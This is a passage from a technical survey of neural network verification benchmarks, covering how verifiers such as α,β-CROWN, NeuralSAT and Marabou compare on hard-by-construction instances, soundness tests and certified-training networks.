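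The verifier ACT got the largest score on any image set, but that score is also the least convincing. ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, although it proved only 35 properties on CIFAR-100. The proposers of the vision-transformer set had removed most queries with known adversarial examples, and they warn that the set may not expose an unsound verifier. ACT also gave ten incorrect results elsewhere in the competition. Without an explanation of how it proved the vision-transformer properties, its score is poor evidence about the underlying method.

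Rankings also vary within image robustness. In *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) compared verifiers on many robustness queries and found no single best one on either CPUs or GPUs. Different verifiers did better on different networks, datasets and values of epsilon, so a verifier with a worse average could still be faster on some queries. They see considerable potential in running several verifiers in parallel or choosing one for each query. Their result makes it harder to attribute a change in ranking to the difference between control and image networks, since changing epsilon on the same dataset may be enough to reorder the verifiers.

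### Graphics processors, engineering and tuning

The competition gives each team a choice of machines that cost the same to rent. In 2026 the top eight tools all used one with a graphics processor. Such processors speed up bound propagation far more than they do linear-programming and MILP solvers. Some of the advantage of linear bounds may therefore come from hardware that became widely available for other reasons. On ACAS Xu, nnenum matched the leaders' proofs without a graphics processor. But it did not enter the CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet sets, so there is no similar comparison for large image networks.

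The tools also now combine several methods. On smaller networks, α,β-CROWN can combine its bounds with the MILP encoding from the MIPVerify paper. Vibecheck includes zonotopes, nnenum's linear sets, MILP, optimized linear bounds and a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors. When such a tool wins, the competition results can't show how much each part contributed.

Differences in engineering effort are just as hard to remove. The α,β-CROWN team draws on a series of papers going back to 2018. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it finished second. A method may therefore rank low because its developers had too little time to program it, and faster programming could make future comparisons fairer.

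The tools also differ in how much they are tuned. NNV's developers choose a different sequence of methods for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's developers use the same settings for all of them. A tool's score on a familiar benchmark therefore partly reflects how much time its developers have spent on it. They have had longer to tune for ACAS Xu, which dates from 2017, than for several of the image benchmarks, which date from 2022 to 2024. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

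## Instances built or chosen to be hard

Comparisons across benchmarks change several things at once. Other researchers have kept the verifiers fixed and deliberately made the queries harder, by selecting queries that simple methods can't settle or by building networks around a known source of difficulty.

### Choosing epsilon and discarding easy queries

The easiest way to adjust a query's difficulty is to change epsilon. Bunel and colleagues objected that earlier tests on convolutional networks used one fixed epsilon, so difficulty depended mainly on network size. They tested each of their two MNIST networks at seven values of epsilon, from 0.11 to 0.14 on the network with 1,226 ReLUs and from 0.14 to 0.175 on the one with 4,804. All these values exceed 0.1, the epsilon Wong and Kolter originally trained for. If Bunel's group kept that training target, its queries lie past the point where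 MIPVerify's developers saw the number of unstable ReLUs jump, which would bring back much of the search that certified training had removed.

The OVAL CIFAR-10 set, a later collection from the same Oxford group, has a separate epsilon for each image. Images differ in how much they must change before the network misclassifies them, so a single epsilon produces many queries that are obviously true or obviously false. Fitting epsilon to each image can avoid both. Ehlers's vehicle queries from 2017 were somewhat similar, because each search closed in on the largest epsilon at which the prediction holds. Bunel and colleagues note that some of these queries are extremely close to the border between true and false properties.

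Certified accuracy at a fixed epsilon describes a network, so it can be used to compare networks. When epsilon is fitted to each image, the share of queries a verifier settles shows only how well it handles borderline cases.

Competition benchmarks often discard easy queries instead. For CIFAR-100, as Ladner and colleagues report, the α,β-CROWN team chose 100 images for each of two residual networks, leaving out any whose robustness plain CROWN bounds could prove. About 18% of the queries have adversarial examples, and the team kept these queries to catch verifiers that report false proofs. For the vision transformers, which were tested on CIFAR-10 with an epsilon of 1/255, the team dropped both the queries that a CROWN-like method proved easily and those for which PGD found an adversarial example with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts.

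Suppose a network classifies 1,000 images correctly, CROWN proves 700 of them robust, and PGD finds adversarial examples for another 200. A filter like the one for vision transformers leaves 100 queries. If a verifier that adds branch and bound proves 60 of them, it scores 60%, while CROWN scores zero. On all 1,000 images, the verifier would score 76% and CROWN 70%. The filtered score is a good measure of what search and tighter bounds add, but it greatly exaggerates how often a user would need them.

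This filter does not obviously favor α,β-CROWN. It discarded queries that every tool starting from CROWN bounds would have proved, including some that a tool with different bounds might have failed to prove. α,β-CROWN's lead on CIFAR-100 therefore doesn't come from easy queries that suit its own relaxation.

The filter also doesn't fully explain why SuperSimple proved nothing on CIFAR-100. It excludes properties that plain CROWN can prove, but SuperSimple also optimizes the slopes, and it still proved none of the 127 properties that α,β-CROWN proved. Either those properties need search, or SuperSimple, which ran without a graphics processor, ran out of time. Konstantin Kaulen built SuperSimple partly to find benchmarks that are too easy, where basic methods settle almost everything and the results no longer distinguish between good verifiers. The malware benchmark is an example.

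### Making stable ReLUs unstable

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, creates harder queries from existing ones. It turns stable ReLUs into unstable ones without changing what the network computes. A simple identity shows that this is possible. Suppose a ReLU's input z runs from 1 to 3, so the ReLU is stable and outputs z. For every z,

z = 2 + max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z)

Replacing the original ReLU with the right-hand side leaves the network's outputs unchanged. But each of the two new ReLUs has an input that ranges from −1 to 1, so a verifier now has to handle two unstable ReLUs.

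At z = 2, both new ReLUs output 0, but their triangle relaxations allow each to output as much as 0.5. The relaxed sum can therefore lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, whereas relaxing the original ReLU introduced no error. Interval arithmetic gives the same range, 1 to 3, before and after the rewrite. The rewrite thus loosens the linear bounds that make DeepPoly and CROWN better than intervals on most networks. A complete verifier can remove this error by splitting on whether z exceeds 2, which makes both new ReLUs linear.

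This is close to an ideal test of the claim that unstable ReLUs make verification hard, because the input region, the property, the correct answer and the margin all stay the same. But the rewrite in this example also adds a unit, so instability may not be the only cause of a slowdown.

The 2026 competition included queries that ReluSplitter had rewritten from four older sets: ACAS Xu, fully connected MNIST networks, the OVAL group's 2021 image set, and a CIFAR set called Biasfield. These had three times the usual time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 120 queries, 96 of them with proofs. NeuralSAT proved 84, PyRAT 70, Bright 58 and SuperSimple 28.

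These totals combine original and rewritten networks, so they don't show how much any verifier slowed down. The set has 20 properties, 104 networks and 120 queries, which is consistent with 20 original queries and five rewrites of each. If so, the 96 true queries are 16 originals and their rewrites, and SuperSimple must have proved at least 12 rewritten queries with plain bounds, without splitting. Destabilizing ReLUs made queries harder for some tools, but a relaxation could still prove some of them, and the two best complete verifiers still succeeded within the longer time limit.

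### Logical formulas written as networks

Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU set tests verifiers on 3-SAT, the logic problem that Katz and colleagues used to prove verification NP-complete. Each of its 100 queries encodes a random formula with 2 to 100 variables and at most five clauses per variable. The network has one hidden layer, with one ReLU for each clause and two for each variable. A counterexample exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the formula. Manino chose 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, so the correct answers are known in advance.

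An encoding with the same number of units shows why relaxations work poorly here. Let each variable x run from 0 (false) to 1 (true). For the clause "x₁ or x₂ or x₃", the unit max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃) outputs 1 if all three variables are false and 0 for any other true-or-false assignment. If a clause negates a variable x, 1 − x replaces x in the unit. For each variable, the penalty max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1) is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. A counterexample must make every clause unit and every penalty 0, so it is a true-or-false assignment that satisfies every clause.

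When every variable is 1/2, all the clause units output 0, and only the penalties, each equal to 1/2, rule this point out. But the triangle relaxation of max(0, 2x − 1) allows an output of 1/2 here, which reduces the penalty to 0. The relaxed problem therefore has a false counterexample for every formula, and a verifier that uses triangle relaxations must split before it can prove anything.

If logical search has an advantage over relaxations, it should appear on this set. NeuralSAT is the competition tool closest to logical search. Kaulen and colleagues describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from modern SAT solvers, with an abstraction of the network that rules out impossible cases. When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, clause learning records the choices responsible so that the solver can avoid repeating that combination.

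In 2026, NeuralSAT, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and Bright all gave the correct answer for all 100 formulas. On CIFAR-100, NeuralSAT had trailed α,β-CROWN by 23 proofs, and Bright, which relies on linear bounds, had trailed it by 38. Both caught up on this set, so Bright gained more than NeuralSAT did. Because four tools got the maximum score, these results can't establish whether clause learning helps. A dedicated SAT solver would solve random formulas of this size almost instantly, so harder formulas might separate the tools.

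Among the lower-scoring tools, PyRAT proved 39 of the 50 unsatisfiable formulas. nnenum proved only three, though it had proved as many ACAS Xu queries as the leaders. SuperSimple reported 31 proofs but received 14 penalties for incorrect results or missing counterexamples, so its score is poor evidence that bounds alone can settle these queries.

### Several sources of difficulty with known answers

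ReluSplitter varies one source of difficulty and takes its answers from existing benchmarks. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) introduced VeriStressGT, a framework that varies several sources and establishes each answer without relying on the verifiers under test. They built 225 robust instances in nine ways and ran five verifiers on them, with a limit of 600 seconds each. They also ran the verifiers on two older image sets, with a limit of 360 seconds. All runs used a 32-core server without a graphics processor.

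One construction, MEAP, uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs can each be negative, but never both at once. For example, if t lies between −2 and 2, then t + 1 and 1 − t each range from −1 to 3, but they always add to 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each input separately, so it allows both ReLUs to output 0. In the "paired biases" construction, a convolutional network computes max(0, s + b) − max(0, s + c) with b greater than c. This difference is never negative, but a relaxation that treats the two ReLUs separately may give it a negative lower bound.

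Another construction, "exact radius", uses a MILP solver to find the smallest epsilon at which the label can change, then sets the query's epsilon just below it. "Input corner" uses a function whose worst case must lie at a corner of the input box. "Constant on box" starts with layers that map the whole box to a single point, followed by a network of any size. "Deep contractive" uses convolutional layers that shrink any change in their input.

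The table shows how many queries each verifier settled correctly. A dash means the tool could not process the network. Marabou is the successor to Reluplex.

| Construction or set | Queries | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | Marabou | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 14 | 13 | 6 | 14 | 2 | – |
| Exact radius | 31 | 19 | 27 | 19 | 19 | 24 |
| Input corner | 22 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 12 | – |
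| Paired biases | 46 | 36 | 35 | 36 | 34 | 31 |
| Constant on box | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
| Deep contractive | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Older MNIST set, fully connected | 90 | 41 | 35 | 47 | 38 | 37 |
| OVAL 2021 image set | 30 | 15 | 18 | 8 | 20 | 3 |

Over the six constructions in the table, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each settled 142 of the 168 queries and PyRAT settled 143, but their results on individual constructions differed widely. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN did far better than the others on MEAP, while NeuralSAT and nnenum did best when epsilon was close to the exact limit. The remaining three constructions use attention layers or polynomial activations, and results on them depend largely on which networks a tool can process.

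Marabou, which descends from Reluplex, had no advantage on networks built to make relaxations loose. It settled only two of the MEAP queries, while PyRAT, which uses zonotopes, settled all of them. Tighter bounds and some splitting can sometimes settle a query that a crude relaxation cannot.

On the OVAL set of image classifiers, however, Marabou settled the most queries, five more than α,β-CROWN. These runs used no graphics processor, so the result strengthens the suspicion that hardware accounts for part of α,β-CROWN's usual lead on image benchmarks, though 30 queries are too few to estimate how much.

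Troxell and colleagues also propose a "Difficulty Profile" of five estimates for each query: the smallest margin found by sampling, the looseness of interval bounds relative to that margin, the share of unstable units, the number of distinct local gradients, and the number of inputs that matter. The last estimate divides the square of the sum of the gradient's absolute values by the sum of their squares. It equals 1 if only one input affects the margin and 784 if all pixels of an MNIST image matter equally.

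These estimates qualify the emphasis on unstable ReLUs, because the share of unstable units had little effect on how often verifiers timed out when few inputs mattered. The input-corner networks had almost no variation in their sampled gradients, but verifiers still slowed down or timed out as the interval bounds got looser. Seven hard queries in the OVAL set had more than 1,000 effective inputs, more than twice as many as any query in the MNIST set. The gap is less striking given that the measure can't exceed the number of inputs, which is only 784 for an MNIST image.

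### Hidden counterexamples

Instances with known answers also make it possible to catch verifiers' errors. When Troxell and colleagues set epsilon to 0.999 times the exact limit, several verifiers wrongly reported adversarial examples, mainly because of numerical tolerances. When they tested values above the limit, they found a bug that caused a popular verifier to declare vulnerable networks robust. Its developers have since fixed the bug.

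SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team proposed, tests whether verifiers produce false proofs. It has 60 queries on two networks, and some of the queries have counterexamples that attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. The designers already know these counterexamples, so they can detect a false proof that would go unnoticed on most benchmarks unless another tool found a valid counterexample.

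In 2026, α,β-CROWN proved 14 properties and found 45 counterexamples, but it also gave one incorrect answer, which cost it points in the overall ranking. Vibecheck proved 14 and found 39 counterexamples without a penalty. SuperSimple's PGD attack found none, as the designers intended, and the tool made no false claims. CORA also found no counterexamples but proved 14 properties. A verifier can be sound and still give no answer on a vulnerable network, so a low score on this set may reflect weak search for counterexamples rather than unreliable proofs. The set tests whether other scores can be trusted, but it provides little evidence about which method proves true properties fastest.

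### Certified training that brings search back

Constructed instances can't show how common such difficulties are in networks that people train for use. ReluSplitter adds unstable ReLUs deliberately, and many of the VeriStressGT networks have weights chosen to make a mathematical argument hold. To estimate how often search is necessary, researchers need trained networks and queries that nobody selected for difficulty. Kaulen collected such data while preparing the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query.

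The networks use MTL-IBP, a certified training method that Alessandro De Palma, Rudy Bunel and others published in 2024. It combines adversarial training with interval bound propagation by minimizing a weighted average of two losses:

L = (1 − w) × loss(attacked image) + w × loss(worst-case scores from intervals)

With w = 0 this is adversarial training, and with w = 1 it trains only on the interval bound. With a small w, training can leave the bounds loose if that helps the network classify attacked images correctly. Suppose one set of weights gives an attack loss of 0.4 and an interval loss of 6, and another gives 0.9 and 1.2. With w = 0.5, the totals are 3.2 and 1.05, so the second set, which has the tighter bounds, has the lower total loss. With w = 0.02, the totals are 0.51 and 0.91, so the first set has the lower total loss.

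The network can then have more unstable ReLUs and more cancellation between units, which can improve accuracy. Interval bounds can no longer prove much about such a network, and even linear bounds may be too loose. The verifier has to compensate by splitting cases.

| Dataset and epsilon | Network | Test accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
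| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

In all, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, the unsuccessful runs alone amount to about 35 days of computing.

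At 2/255, the interval-trained CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues had a test accuracy of about 70% and a certified accuracy of 50%. The standard MTL-IBP network reaches 84% and 66%. Its test accuracy is close to that of Gowal's adversarially trained network, for which the MILP solver had no useful result. The architectures and verifiers also differ, so the gain can't all be attributed to the new loss.

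Timeouts are much rarer at 8/255, even though the boxes are four times as wide. This is partly because these networks misclassify over 40% of the images, which leaves fewer to verify. But even among correctly classified images, the timeout rate is only 2.3% for the standard network at 8/255, compared with 16.8% for the wide one at 2/255. This is probably because intervals widen with epsilon, so training for 8/255 has to put more weight on the bound to get any proofs, which makes the network less accurate but easier to verify.

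The competition benchmark takes ten queries from each network and deliberately overrepresents the slow ones. For each network, Kaulen chose two queries that α,β-CROWN had settled within 10 seconds, two that took up to 100 seconds, three that took up to 1,000, and three that timed out. In the competition, α,β-CROWN settled 38 of the 60, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. α,β-CROWN's lead is partly due to how the queries were chosen, since it had already settled 42 of them. SuperSimple's attack found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but its bounds did not prove any of the queries.

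The timeouts also make it uncertain which training result is better. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is almost six points below the standard network's, but a stronger verifier could reverse their order. If all the unsettled images turned out to be robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.
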